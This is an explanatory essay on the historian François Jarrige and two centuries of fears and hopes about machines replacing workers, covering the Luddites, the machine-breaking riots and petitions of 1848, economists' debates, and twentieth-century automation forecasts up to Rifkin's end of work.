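# François Jarrige on AI and the history of fears that machines will replace workers

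## Who is François Jarrige, and what does he argue?

François Jarrige is a French historian of industrialization who has taught at the University of Burgundy, in Dijon, since 2010. He studies how Europeans responded to machines from the late eighteenth century onwards, especially those who objected: textile workers, printers, farm labourers, early socialists and, later, ecologists. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 revived two old predictions, that machines are about to take most people's jobs and that they are about to free people from drudgery. Jarrige argues that both predictions have recurred with successive waves of machines for two centuries. In his view, work has changed, often for the worse, but has not disappeared, and societies have had more say over their machines than either prediction implies.

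In 2003 Jarrige wrote a dissertation on French workers' resistance to machines, and in December 2007 he defended a 797-page doctoral thesis on machine breaking in France, England and Belgium between 1780 and 1860. The jury included Eric Hobsbawm, the British historian who, as Liliane Perez (2010) recalls in *Les machines en procès*, had refused to read machine breaking as a simple rejection of machines. The thesis became a book two years later, *Au temps des « tueuses de bras »*. In it, Jarrige (2009) treats the birth of industrial society as a long confrontation between rival practices and rival ideas of the future, and denies that it followed a single inevitable path.

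The title means "In the time of the killers of hands". *Bras* literally means "arms", but French speakers also use it for labourers, as English speakers use "hands". The killers are machines, which destroy the demand for workers' labour. *Tueuse* ("killer") is feminine because *machine* is a feminine noun. The 2003 dissertation was titled "From the 'killer of hands' to the tamed machine".

*Technocritiques* (2014) widened the subject to two hundred years of criticism of technology, by philosophers and poets as well as workers. The title of *On arrête (parfois) le progrès* (2022) changes the French proverb *on n'arrête pas le progrès*, "you can't stop progress", to say that sometimes you can. Jarrige had already described the proverb, in the title of a 2021 article, as a modern myth invented before 1914. The 2022 book's subtitle joins history to *décroissance*, or degrowth, the idea that rich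 societies should produce and consume less. He also sits on the editorial board of *Terrestres*, an ecological review, and writes openly as a historian with a cause.

### The vocabulary

Mechanization is the use of machines to do work that people once did by hand. A threshing machine, which beats the grain out of the ear, mechanizes a job that labourers used to do in barns through the winter. Automation means that the machine also runs and corrects itself with little human control. For example, a boiler with a thermostat needs no stoker to watch the temperature. The word "automation" spread only after 1945, and nobody in the 1810s would have used it to describe a loom.

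Technological unemployment is the loss of work because of machines or methods that need less labour. Jarrige (2009), in *Dire le refus des machines*, quotes a petition from workers at Châlons, in Champagne, who complained in the winter of 1848–49 that a dozen men with machines took all the proceeds of a job while two hundred others were out of work. Deskilling happens when an employer splits or simplifies a job so that it needs less skill and gives the worker less control. Jarrige (2025), in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, a review of a book by the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell, repeats Carbonell's example of translators who used to write and now correct a machine's draft. These translators still have jobs, so a count of jobs would not show the change.

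According to Jean-Claude Simard's *François Jarrige. Technocritiques* (2016), Jarrige took the word *technocritique* from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. It refers to the varied tradition of criticizing both particular technologies and the belief that technical change is always progress. Parents who own phones but ask a school to keep tablets out of the classroom belong to this tradition. Technological fatalism is the belief that a technology will spread whatever people decide, so they can only adapt. A manager expresses it when he tells his staff that new software is coming whether they like it or not.

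### The argument

In *Technocritiques*, as quoted by Guillaume Tremblay-Boily (2017) in *François Jarrige, Technocritiques*, Jarrige writes that opposition to machines follows "a cyclical and discontinuous rhythm". It accompanies each reorganization of industry and grows in times of crisis. It declined in the 1850s, in the 1920s and above all after the Second World War. Optimism about machines is just as old. Jarrige shows that in February 1848 the republican newspaper *La Réforme* called the machine a revolutionary and democratic power and compared it to the multiplication of the loaves. In *L'invention de « l'ouvrier-machine »*, Jarrige (2018) traces the idea of the "worker-machine" through the first half of the nineteenth century, when some writers expected industry to produce a stupefied slave and others a pure intelligence. In *Machines et socialismes à l’ère industrielle*, he finds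 that the debate extended beyond the workshops to manufacturers, artists, economists and philosophers.

Jarrige describes how protest against machines rises and falls, which is not quite the same as a pattern in forecasts of job losses. Protest that grows in an economic slump may also be as much a response to the slump as to the machines. His examples do show that neither the fear nor the promise is unique to computers.

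Jarrige also argues that people who predict the end of work and people who predict the end of toil both tend to describe technical change as something that happens to a society, without anyone in particular deciding on it. He traces this habit to a doctrine of progress that took hold after 1850. According to Contretemps' review *À vos ordres Général Ludd ?*, he gives the doctrine three traits: history evolves along a line, technical progress amounts to social progress, and techniques are separable from their effects. Anyone who accepts the first trait will see critics as merely behind. Clément Mabi (2016), in *Comment arrêter le progrès*, sees the same mechanism in Jarrige's treatment of the word "adaptation". On this reading, technological optimists tell people that they must adapt, and can then dismiss anyone who refuses as reactionary or nostalgic.

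Jarrige directs most of this criticism at enthusiasts. It also applies to gloomy forecasts, because writers who predict mass unemployment usually treat the machine's arrival as settled and discuss only how to cope. The machine breakers were not fatalists, though, because they thought they could get rid of the machines they feared.

In 2025 Jarrige wrote that technological upheavals keep reinventing work and do not make it vanish. He was summarizing an earlier book by Carbonell, so the claim belongs to both men. In *Technocritiques* Jarrige contrasts the pre-industrial tool, which extended the hand and skill of its user, with the industrial machine, which its operator no longer fully controls. Employers often wanted this loss of control. In an example of Jarrige's that Tremblay-Boily cites, dealers in the mid-nineteenth century sold threshing machines to large landowners with the promise of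 easier supervision of the workforce and an escape from the "despotism" of the day labourers.

Jarrige's archives contain much evidence for the part of this claim about how employers used machines to reorganize and control labour. But he cannot use records of riots and petitions to settle whether the total amount of work shrinks, because that is a question about whole economies over decades.

The claim about choice is better supported. Jarrige calls resistance one dimension of a "complex process of sociotechnical negotiation", in which a society works out its relation to its material objects. He presents the conflicts of the early nineteenth century as a contest between mass production, which used specialized machines and unskilled labour, and flexible production, in which skilled workers used small machines that they could adapt and improve. Artisans who fought the big machines were defending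 a technical option that still had room to develop.

Jarrige uses the motor car to show how one technology prevails over others. The first cars belonged to the rich, and the public complained of noise, obstruction, speed and danger, and several times rallied behind strict regulation. Manufacturers responded with advertising, magazines, motoring clubs and international exhibitions, and in the United States they bought tram companies to dismantle them. After the First World War, most people regarded critics of the car as backward. Sometimes force was used instead of persuasion. In 1946, when villagers in Savoy opposed a hydroelectric dam that would drive them from their homes, the French state sent as many policemen as the village had inhabitants.

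If people chose these things, in conflict and with unequal means, they could have chosen otherwise, and they still can. Jarrige ends *Technocritiques* by arguing for "inaction and slowing down", and for separating the idea of progress from technical change so that technology is no longer the only measure of a society's happiness. He points out that societies have already dropped technologies they once celebrated, including supersonic airliners, asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFC gases. These cases show that reversal is possible, but they are a weaker guide to labour-saving machines. Asbestos, DDT and CFCs were opposed because they damaged health or the environment, whereas the owner of a machine that merely replaces workers has a steady reason to keep it.

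### Two views that resemble his

Jarrige accepts that machines such as the loom did not end work, but he rejects the conclusion that today's workers need not worry. In a passage that Contretemps quotes, he lists what workers thought a new machine endangered: their wages, working conditions, way of life, freedom and dignity. Higher employment fifty years later would not have resolved any of these complaints for the people who made them. Many of the protesters also understood the machines very well and could foresee their effects.

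Jarrige holds that techniques are central to human activity, so opposing them as such would make no sense, though others take him for an enemy of technology. He is interested in the divide between those who regard techniques as neutral tools and those who see them as "instruments of power and domination". Workers who broke a machine, he writes, were judging a particular method in a particular situation. The same artisans had themselves produced many small innovations.

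### *Technocritiques* and its reviewers

Jarrige divides the book into three parts of four chapters each. The first, "The invention of industrialism", covers roughly 1800 to 1850, when the benefits of machines were not obvious and many different groups criticised them. The second, "The age of machines", a phrase from Thomas Carlyle, runs from about 1850 to 1945. In this period faith in progress marginalised critics, and trade unions turned from fighting machines to bargaining over pay and hours, although doubts returned after the First World War and in the 1930s. The third, "Modernizations and catastrophes", goes from 1945 to the present and covers the post-war enthusiasm for growth, the ecological criticism of the 1970s, a "return to order" in the 1980s, and later fights over genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. He had used much the same structure in *Face au monstre mécanique*,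 a short popular history published in 2009. *Ludd est de retour*, a review of that book and the thesis in Contretemps, warmly praised both but argued that he should have distinguished technique, the know-how in all human toolmaking, from technology, the modern alliance of science and industry.

Reviewers agreed that *Technocritiques* is a learned book. Simard called it a remarkable synthesis, and Tremblay-Boily regretted only that it covers some episodes quickly. Mabi found the last part thinner than the rest and some of its connections forced. He doubted, for example, that computer hackers are the new Luddites, heirs of the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He also noted that campaigns against surveillance or for the environment are often more about a technology's social consequences than the technology itself.

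The 2014 review in Contretemps, a journal of the radical left, makes a deeper criticism. The reviewer complains that Jarrige never defines "technique", which lets him gather machine breakers, novelists and anti-nuclear campaigners into one tradition that they might not have recognized. The reviewer argues that the Luddites were fighting capital, and that they attacked machines because these were their masters' investments and a convenient place to apply pressure. On this view, Jarrige is wrong to say that workers were rejecting forms of domination built into the machines. The reviewer also objects when Jarrige writes that "we" have handed our lives over to machines and could choose to slow down, because a small class of owners makes most of the choices. The reviewer adds that a history of women and technology would have had much less to say about refusal and much more about the struggle for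 access.

If ownership is the whole problem in this disagreement, workers should try to take over the machines, but that will not be enough if some machines impose a hierarchy on whoever runs them. Each side has examples in its favour. A village cooperative could own a threshing machine and share out the hours it saves, whereas a nuclear power station needs central control and guards under any owner. Jarrige added an afterword on "the fetishism of the machine" to the 2016 paperback, and his later writing gives more weight to the employer's role. In 2025 he reported, with evident sympathy, Carbonell's thesis that AI degrades work as a tool "in the hands of companies".

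Mabi raises a harder objection, that Jarrige wants societies to decide together which technologies they adopt but doesn't explain in the book how they would do so. France has procedures for this, such as public debates and citizens' conferences, though Mabi concedes that they have worked badly. Jarrige is more critical and rejects them, arguing that organizers get round critics by fixing the terms of discussion in advance, but he doesn't describe a procedure he would accept.

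## Were workers right to fear machines in the nineteenth century?

The machinery question, the nineteenth-century debate over whether machines help or harm workers, troubled even people who admired industry. Adolphe Blanqui, a liberal economist who taught in Paris, wrote in the late 1830s that producers had not foreseen that machines would bring them "so much power and so many worries". Jarrige quotes Blanqui in his own essay on machines and socialism.

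Protesters and economists often argued about different things. A machine can ruin the workers it replaces without reducing the total amount of work in the country. Most protesters were talking about their own trade and town, which they knew well. Economists usually answered with claims about the whole nation, for which nobody yet had figures.

### Breaking machines

The Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an imaginary leader called Ned Ludd. They began around Nottingham, where knitters accused employers of using frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings at reduced wages. The knitters did not object to machinery in general, as their trade had used knitting frames for two centuries. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French collective that campaigns against new technologies, reprints a notice posted in Nottingham on 26 March 1811, promising fifty gold coins for information leading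 to a conviction. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked machines that did the trimming, and in Lancashire crowds attacked power looms. Parliament made frame breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January.

Jarrige's comparison of England, France and Belgium makes the Luddites look less exceptional. According to Perez, Jarrige found that cotton workers in Normandy rioted often and violently in the last years of the old monarchy, when machines arrived during an economic crisis, but seldom after 1800, when spinning mills spread gradually. Printers resisted machines in France but not in England. Most rioters were artisans and journeymen with a settled place in their communities, and few were factory hands. They often carefully dismantled machines so that nobody could repair them. Governments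 punished the rioters, harshly in England, but officials in England and France sometimes listened to them, and a riot could bring an employer to negotiate.

Jarrige reconstructs one such riot from the file of the local assize court. On 28 February 1848, four days after the French king abdicated, officials were going round Romilly-sur-Seine, a small hosiery town in Champagne, to announce the Republic. A group of workers gathered to shouts of "Down with the circular frames!" These machines, which employers had recently brought to the town, knitted a continuous tube of fabric much faster than a knitter could work on an ordinary frame. The crowd destroyed nearly a hundred of them, worth about 40,000 francs, or some 20,000 days' pay for a worker earning two francs a day. *Évènement à Romilly-sur-Seine le 29 février 1848*, a database record by Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu (2025), classes the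 event as a labour conflict and dates it a day later.

The rioters kept saying that they wanted only the circular frames and would touch no other property. The police commissioner, who could not stop them, testified that spectators applauded in the street. He said that most of the people who had come out of curiosity when they heard the drum approved of the destruction and thought the workers should be left to get on with it. Jarrige explains that the new Republic had proclaimed a right to work, and that the workers of Romilly saw the attack as following from that right.

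The Republic's leaders disagreed, and the authorities soon condemned and repressed this kind of violence. Within days of the revolution, the newspaper *L'Atelier* ran an article headed "Let us not break the machines" and told workers to blame selfish and short-sighted governments instead.

### What the petitioners of 1848 wanted

Other workers wrote to the authorities. Jarrige collected about forty petitions, from 1848 and the months that followed, asking for machines to be banned or limited. He warns that machines were far from the main grievance in spring 1848, when workers complained more about subcontracting and pay rates. Textile workers were the largest group of petitioners, but sawyers from Rouen and Lyon, Paris printers, and farm labourers who threshed grain in winter also wrote. In the cotton villages of Alsace, some manufacturers signed alongside their workers because the same competitors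 threatened both.

Their most common complaint was about wages. Nailmakers in the Ardennes said they used to earn two francs a day or a little more, and now earned one franc at most. The women in Paris who cut the fur from rabbit skins for hatters had once made 10 to 12 francs a week, enough to feed their children and have their daughters taught a trade. They now made 50 to 75 centimes a day, and they blamed machines that only the richest masters could afford. Petitioners have a reason to exaggerate, and 1848 was a year of bankruptcies and idle looms. Jarrige concedes that mechanization alone did not cause the distress, but he holds that it pushed wages down in some trades. Only the linen weavers of Lisieux in Normandy still argued that machines made worse goods, which was no longer generally true by mid-century.

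The nailmakers asked the government to abolish the machines in their department. Most petitioners had noticed that such demands failed, and asked for milder measures. Knitters in the Oise, north of Paris, wanted a licence duty on circular frames in proportion to the "rapid and considerable" work they did, with an exemption for ordinary frames. The Paris printers asked the government to reserve some of its orders for hand presses. At Fleury-sur-Andelle, in Normandy, three hundred workers proposed that every industrial town have a commission to regulate the introduction of machines, with half its members theorists and half practical men. Their proposal outlined the kind of procedure that Mabi found missing from Jarrige's book.

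The idea of taxing machines was older. A booklet published in Britain in 1780 had proposed it because spinning machines were replacing workers, and between 1830 and 1833 petitioners brought the demand to Parliament, which never introduced such a tax. The tax would let machines keep running but narrow the cost gap between machine-made and handmade goods, giving hand workers more time. When a small stocking manufacturer asked for one in France in 1849, the politician who reported on his petition, himself a sugar refiner, called the tax a ban on "human genius" and recommended laws on child labour and Sunday rest instead.

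Economists also objected that a country that limited its use of machines would lose out to foreign competitors. Textile workers in Alsace had anticipated this objection and asked for limits agreed with the other popular governments of Europe. Such an agreement seemed conceivable for a few months in 1848, when revolutions were breaking out across the continent.

Officials rejected every call for a ban. The Ministry of Commerce told one group of nailmakers that their hatred of machines was "insane" and might be criminal. When a miller objected to threshing machines, the prefect of the Vosges praised them for saving farmers time that they could spend improving their land. He did not mention the labourers who had lived on threshing wages through the winter.

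### What the socialists hoped for

In 1846 a manufacturer at Elbeuf, a wool town in Normandy, imported a machine for sorting wool. A rumour spread that it would replace the women who sorted the wool, and within days a crowd was stoning the factory. Workers put up barricades, and the unrest lasted until troops arrived and the authorities arrested about a hundred people. A manufacturers' newspaper blamed the Fourierists, followers of the social theorist Charles Fourier, for encouraging such violence. Jarrige uses their reply to show that most socialists were far from wanting to break machines. In their own newspaper, the Fourierists called machines the "material salvation" of humanity. They agreed with the economists about the industrial benefits but disagreed about the social results and what to do during the transition. They argued that because the state shielded manufacturers from foreign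 competition, it should also shield workers from machines by taxing those who used them.

Other socialists cared more about who owned the machines. Louis Blanc, who joined the revolutionary government in 1848, called machines under free competition "murderous weapons", because an employer who could afford them could destroy those who could not. He wanted the state to reward inventors and make each discovery available to everyone at once. He thought machines would then lighten workers' tasks and give them leisure to use their minds, instead of starving them. Constantin Pecqueur wanted compensation for displaced workers in the meantime. Étienne Cabet, a lawyer turned communist, imagined a republic called Icaria in which machines did all the labour and workers invented and directed them. Jarrige thinks Cabet was popular among artisans because he promised to use machines to restore the independence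 that machines were taking from them.

Fourier had given machines no role in his ideal community, and doubted that more production would necessarily improve life. After his death in 1837, his disciple Victor Considerant, an engineer, filled the same community with machines, including lifts that delivered ready-laid tables to the banqueting halls. By then most socialists regarded machines as neutral and blamed the harm on ownership and competition. This view made it easier to accept the factory now and hope for a better use of it later. Cabet at least saw that the work would have to change as well as the owner, but he relied on inventions that did not exist.

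### The economists' answer, and Ricardo's doubts

Liberal economists thought that machines would benefit workers without any change of ownership. They argued that a machine makes a product cheaper, so people buy more of it and spend whatever they save on other things, which somebody has to make. Workers are also needed to build the machines. Karl Marx attacked this reasoning as the "theory of compensation". *The labour market causes and consequences of general purpose technological progress* (Ridolfi, Squicciarini and Weisdorf, 2020) describes a similar modern version, in which cheaper goods lead to more spending, more demand for labour and so more jobs.

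Suppose that a thousand knitters in one town each make one pair of stockings a day. Labour is the only cost, and a pair sells for one franc, which is also the daily wage. A new frame, which for simplicity costs nothing, then cuts the labour in each pair by four fifths. Two hundred knitters can now make the thousand pairs. The number of jobs is output multiplied by the labour in each pair, so to keep everyone at work the town must sell five times as many:

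5,000 pairs × 1/5 of a day = 1,000 days' work.

This is possible because the price has fallen to 20 centimes, so customers can buy five thousand pairs for the thousand francs they spent before. But the price of stockings also includes yarn. If yarn had made up half the original price, the price would fall by only 40%, and customers would have to spend three times as much as before to keep every knitter in work.

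If sales only double in the simple case, making two thousand pairs takes four hundred knitters, and six hundred lose their jobs. Customers spend four hundred francs a day on stockings instead of a thousand, which leaves six hundred for furniture or coal. That could pay six hundred workers a franc a day each. Employment in the country is back where it started, but the knitting trade has lost 60% of its jobs. The new jobs may be in a mining district two hundred kilometres away, where the owner would rather hire a man of twenty than a knitter of fifty. The bakers and landlords who lived off the knitters' wages lose money too.

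In 1801, the French writer Pierre-Édouard Lemontey doubted that machine building and extra consumption would provide work for everyone left idle. Marx added that the economists left out the first victims, who suffered and died during the transition. Even displaced workers who find new jobs may earn less. Bengtsson, van Maarseveen and Poignant (2022), in *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution*, followed Swedish ironworkers through linked census records and found that those who lost their jobs were more likely to move within the country and ended up in occupations that paid around 10% less.

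David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his day, accepted the case for machines until 1821, when he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*. He imagined an employer who spends £13,000 a year on wages and takes £2,000 in profit. One year the employer sets half his men to building a machine, so he ends the year with the machine but only half the usual stock of food and other necessaries. After taking his profit, he has £5,500 left for the next year's wages. His profit is unchanged, but he has to dismiss more than half of his workers. New spending cannot make up for this, because there are fewer goods to support labour anywhere. Ricardo concluded that the workers' opinion of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". He expected less harm where employers paid for machines gradually out of savings, and he opposed discouraging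 machines because capital would then go abroad.

Compensation could be real but temporary. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* describes how factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s, which sharply increased demand for hand-loom weavers and raised their earnings. Those high earnings also gave inventors a reason to mechanize weaving. As power looms spread, the price of cloth fell, and the weavers' prosperity gave way to poverty and unemployment. A weaver's son who took up the trade in the good years had made a sensible choice given the evidence he had.

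### The hand-spinners

The same cheap yarn had put the spinners out of work. Before the factories, women spun wool, cotton and flax at home on a wheel, often between spells of farm work. According to the economic historian Joyce Burnette, it could take as many as ten spinners to supply one weaver. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in the journal *Past & Present*, Benjamin Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, worked as spinners around 1770. Spinning was probably the largest source of work outside agriculture.

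Nobody kept unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider searched more than two hundred written sources for remarks on whether women could find work. Three of these sources cover many places. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770 and reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in 1797, still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In the 1830s a royal commission on poor relief sent questions to parishes, and 1,563 replied. Of these, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 14% reported none, and 19% reported seasonal work. The 19% partly overlaps with the 34%.

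Schneider then compared the same places at both dates. Around 1770 only one of them had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work. An earlier version of the research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first effects to the 1780s and traces them until at least the mid-1830s, a period of about fifty years that was longer than many spinners' working lives.

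Spinning could not have created enough new jobs to replace those lost to machines. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, so the country would have needed more than a hundred times as much yarn to keep the same number of people spinning. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population worked in the new factory jobs, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find other kinds of work.

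Some people were left without work, but Schneider cannot say how many, because the parish replies describe how much work there was without counting the people who lacked it. Machines were a large part of the cause, since a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, but by the 1830s the countryside also had other troubles, including low farm prices and a growing population. Schneider rejects the suggestion that women simply came to prefer housework or leisure. He thinks the loss of spinning probably helps to explain why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

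This strongly supports Jarrige's view that fear of machines was reasonable. It also qualifies his claim that machines change work without abolishing it. The claim may hold for Britain as a whole, but many village women lost their paid work and found little to replace it. The scale of protest does not show how much work people lost. Crowds attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, but the famous machine breakers are the Luddites, who were mostly men and worked in much smaller trades. Women who spun alone at home, between other tasks, were badly placed to organize and easy for later historians to overlook.

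### The steam engines

Some measurements suggest that workers had less to fear. France held its first two industrial censuses in the 1840s and 1860s, as steam power was spreading. In *The Effect of Mechanisation on Labour*, Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf (2023) compared 2,614 local industries, such as wool milling in a particular district, that were active at both dates. Employment grew 122% more in those that adopted steam between the censuses than in those that did not. Men's wages grew 20% more, and women's 31% more. Labour's share of revenue did not change significantly.

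Industries might have bought steam engines because they were already growing. Ridolfi and his colleagues therefore estimated the effect of steam using each district's distance from coal and from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, the northern mining town where the first commercial engine in France had pumped water since 1732. Districts closer to either were more likely to use steam, and neither distance should depend on how well a local industry was doing. The method fails if coal helped industry in other ways, such as by attracting railways or metalworks, so they adjusted for these. A simpler comparison without the distances also gave positive results, though generally smaller ones.

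They give the example of an iron foundry near Besançon, in eastern France. In 1835 its owner wanted more water power from the river Doubs, but his plan would have left too little water for boats. He bought two steam engines instead, and hired eight more blacksmiths, a foreman and a mechanic.

An engine like this replaces a river or a horse as a source of power. It lets a workshop run all year and grow, and the workshop still needs smiths at the forge. A spinning machine, by contrast, replaces the spinner, and the machines that the knitters of Romilly attacked did the knitting. The two studies can therefore both be right, and a worker in 1848 would have been wise to ask what work a new machine was going to do.

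The census comparison also leaves out 1,225 of the 3,839 local industries in the first census, nearly a third, because they were not active in both censuses. Steam-powered competitors may have driven some of them out of business, in which case the comparison misses the workers who lost their jobs. And if a steam mill takes customers from a hand workshop in the next district, employment grows faster at the mill even when total employment stays the same.

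The evidence on how the gains were shared is less settled. In 2020 Ridolfi and colleagues reported that steam-powered industries paid labour a smaller share of output and employed more children, but neither finding appears in the 2023 results. The newest version, *Labour-Friendly Steam Power* (Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, 2026), uses a different method and again finds more jobs and higher wages. *Flowers of Evil?* (Franck and Galor, 2018) looked at a longer period and found that the French departments that industrialized most intensively in the mid-nineteenth century were richer for some decades but poorer by the early twenty-first century.

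The steam results confirm Jarrige's point that mechanization did not put an end to work, and they count against any general claim that it made workers poorer. They don't show whether he is right about control, because the census recorded a blacksmith's wage but not whether he set his own pace or worked under a foreman. The higher wages may even mean that steam called for more skill, as Ridolfi and colleagues argued in 2020.

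François Vatin, in *Industrialisation, division du travail et compétences ouvrières*, gives another reason to doubt that work was steadily deskilled. People have spent longer in education over the same two centuries, which would be odd if their jobs had needed less and less skill. Vatin thinks the debate was really about economic independence, and that critics of machines were often objecting to wage labour. The socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon made a similar point in the 1840s, writing that machines had promised freedom and brought slavery, by which he meant wage labour. On that reading, a blacksmith at Besançon could earn more than his father and still have lost what his father valued most, a forge of his own.

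## How did the fears and promises return in the twentieth century?

The petitioners of 1848 complained about machines that were already in their towns. In the twentieth century, more of the worry came from economists, engineers and mathematicians, who made predictions about whole countries. They often gave dates, most of which have now passed. In a 2024 interview with *Les Mondes du travail*, the British labour researcher Ursula Huws said that experts forecasting the future of work had mostly been spectacularly wrong.

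### Technological unemployment between the wars

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous in a 1930 essay, "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". He thought this unemployment would pass once people found new uses for the labour they saved. He predicted that by 2030 people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times richer and could manage on a fifteen-hour week. In France, the former banker Jacques Duboin published *La grande relève des hommes par la machine* (1932), on machines taking over from people, and wanted everyone to have an income whether or not industry needed them.

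Unemployment in the United States reached about a quarter of the workforce in 1933 but fell below 2% during the Second World War, when factories had more machinery than ever. A shortage of spending therefore explains most of the Depression's unemployment, as Keynes argued in 1936. His forecast of rising wealth has held up well, but full-time employees still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted.

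Machines did destroy particular jobs in these years. The American telephone company AT&T replaced many of its operators, mostly young women, with automatic exchanges. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) compared cities before and after the change. Young women who entered the labour market after the change found other jobs, such as secretarial work. Women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who worked were often in worse-paid occupations.

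Jarrige's account of the period is less about unemployment. According to Contretemps, he links the revival of criticism in the 1930s to the industrial slaughter of the First World War, and discusses writers such as Simone Weil, Lewis Mumford and Walter Benjamin. He also includes Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times* (1936), in which the hero's job on an assembly line drives him mad and the line swallows him. *Utopies, dystopies et contre-utopies autour de l'homme et la machine* treats this scene as an attack on work that stupefies people and enslaves them to the machine.

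### Automation in the 1950s and 1960s

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things control themselves through feedback. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted that automatic factories would become established in ten to twenty years. He expected them to cause far more unemployment than in the 1930s. In 1956, the Quebec economist Albert Faucher presented this warning alongside the opposite view of a Ford vice-president.

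In 1964 a group of American academics and activists told President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and income. They asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. A national commission answered in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand. By then tax cuts and the Vietnam War had raised demand, and unemployment stayed below 4% until the end of the decade. Even so, the commission recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for poor families.

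Jarrige finds that hostility to machines was weakest after 1945, just when experts were making these forecasts of a jobless economy. In his account, automation removed many manual tasks in the 1950s and pushed some one-industry regions, especially textile ones, into crisis, but unions kept bargaining over pay and hours instead of opposing it. Jarrige regrets this, according to Contretemps. But bargaining made sense for a union when other jobs were plentiful. In 1960, for example, dockers on the American west coast accepted new cargo-handling machinery in return for job guarantees and better pensions. The agreement protected registered dockers but not the younger men whom the docks would otherwise have hired, who had no reason to know that they had lost anything.

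### What happened to the jobs that remained

Some sociologists asked how machines and managers changed the work itself. Jarrige names Georges Friedmann and Harry Braverman as forerunners of Carbonell's argument that AI extends Taylorism, and adds the historian David Noble. Jarrige's own interest in employers who bought threshing machines to escape the "despotism" of day labourers follows the same line of thought.

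Taylorism is a management method that divides work into small, timed tasks planned by someone other than the worker. It is named after the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who complained that skilled workers knew more about their jobs than their managers did and could therefore set their own pace. In 1913, workers at the Renault car factory near Paris went on strike against being timed with stopwatches, but the strike failed.

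The French sociologist Friedmann called the result "work in crumbs" in *Le travail en miettes* (1956). He thought industry could avoid this fragmentation, and described an experiment at IBM where managers had machine operators once again set up their own machines and inspect the parts they made.

Braverman, an American who had been a coppersmith, was more pessimistic. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) he argued that employers separate the planning of work from its execution because this gives them control and also saves money. The saving does not depend on any machine. Suppose a craftsman earning $6 an hour spends ten hours on an order, half on difficult work and half on simple work. His wages come to $60. If the employer keeps him for the difficult half and gives the rest to someone earning $3 an hour, the wages fall to

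5 × $6 + 5 × $3 = $45.

The order still takes ten hours of work, but half of those hours now pay half as much, and the person doing them has little chance to learn the trade. Critics replied that Braverman idealized the old crafts and underestimated how often workers resisted such schemes. He also paid less attention to new skilled occupations, which help explain the longer schooling Vatin points to.

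Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is about machine tools, which cut metal into parts. In the 1940s a machinist worked from a drawing and decided how fast to run the tool, how deep to cut and in what order to make the cuts. Engineers who wanted the tool to run by itself had two ways to automate it. With record-playback, which General Electric developed just after the war, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape, which it could then replay. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the drawing into numbers on punched tape, which the machine followed. Engineers at MIT demonstrated this method in 1952 with money from the US Air Force.

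Record-playback required a skilled machinist for every new part, and his way of working became the program. With numerical control, the office decided the speed and the method, and the person at the machine could in principle just load the metal and watch. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly for this reason, after a great wave of strikes in 1945 and 1946. The Air Force, which cared little about the expense, bought numerically controlled machines for its contractors, and General Electric dropped record-playback.

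Numerical control also had a technical advantage. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which a machinist could not reliably cut by hand and so could not record. Noble's argument is stronger for ordinary workshops, which made simpler parts and could have used the cheaper method. Even there, managers got less control than they hoped for. Programs contained mistakes and tools wore down, so employers often still wanted an experienced machinist at the machine.

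When computers made it possible to write programs on the shop floor, Arndt Sorge and colleagues (1983) compared factories in Britain and West Germany. German firms more often let machinists do the programming, while British firms more often gave it to a separate office. This supports Jarrige's view that people choose how to use a technology. It also supports the Contretemps reviewer's criticism that Jarrige located domination too much in the machines, because machinists had different amounts of control over similar machines.

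Record-playback would not necessarily have saved jobs. Kurt Vonnegut, who worked in General Electric's publicity department in the late 1940s, criticized a similar technique in his novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which engineers record a master machinist's movements and use the recording to run lathe after lathe without him. The choice Noble described was about who would control the work, which is a separate question from how many workers would be needed.

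Jarrige draws on this tradition with some reservations. In *Technocritiques*, he argues that post-war sociologists of work helped make criticism of technical change "inaudible" by showing how complicated workplace relations were. Friedmann was the leading figure in that field in France.

### Jeremy Rifkin and the end of work

In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin argued that computers would bring the world close to an economy without workers. Farm labourers had once moved to factories, and factory workers to offices and shops. Rifkin thought computers were now eliminating jobs in all of these places at once, and that no new sector was large enough to employ everyone who lost their job. He proposed a shorter working week and paid work in voluntary organizations. The book attracted attention in France, where more than one worker in ten was unemployed, and the former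 prime minister Michel Rocard wrote a preface to the translation.

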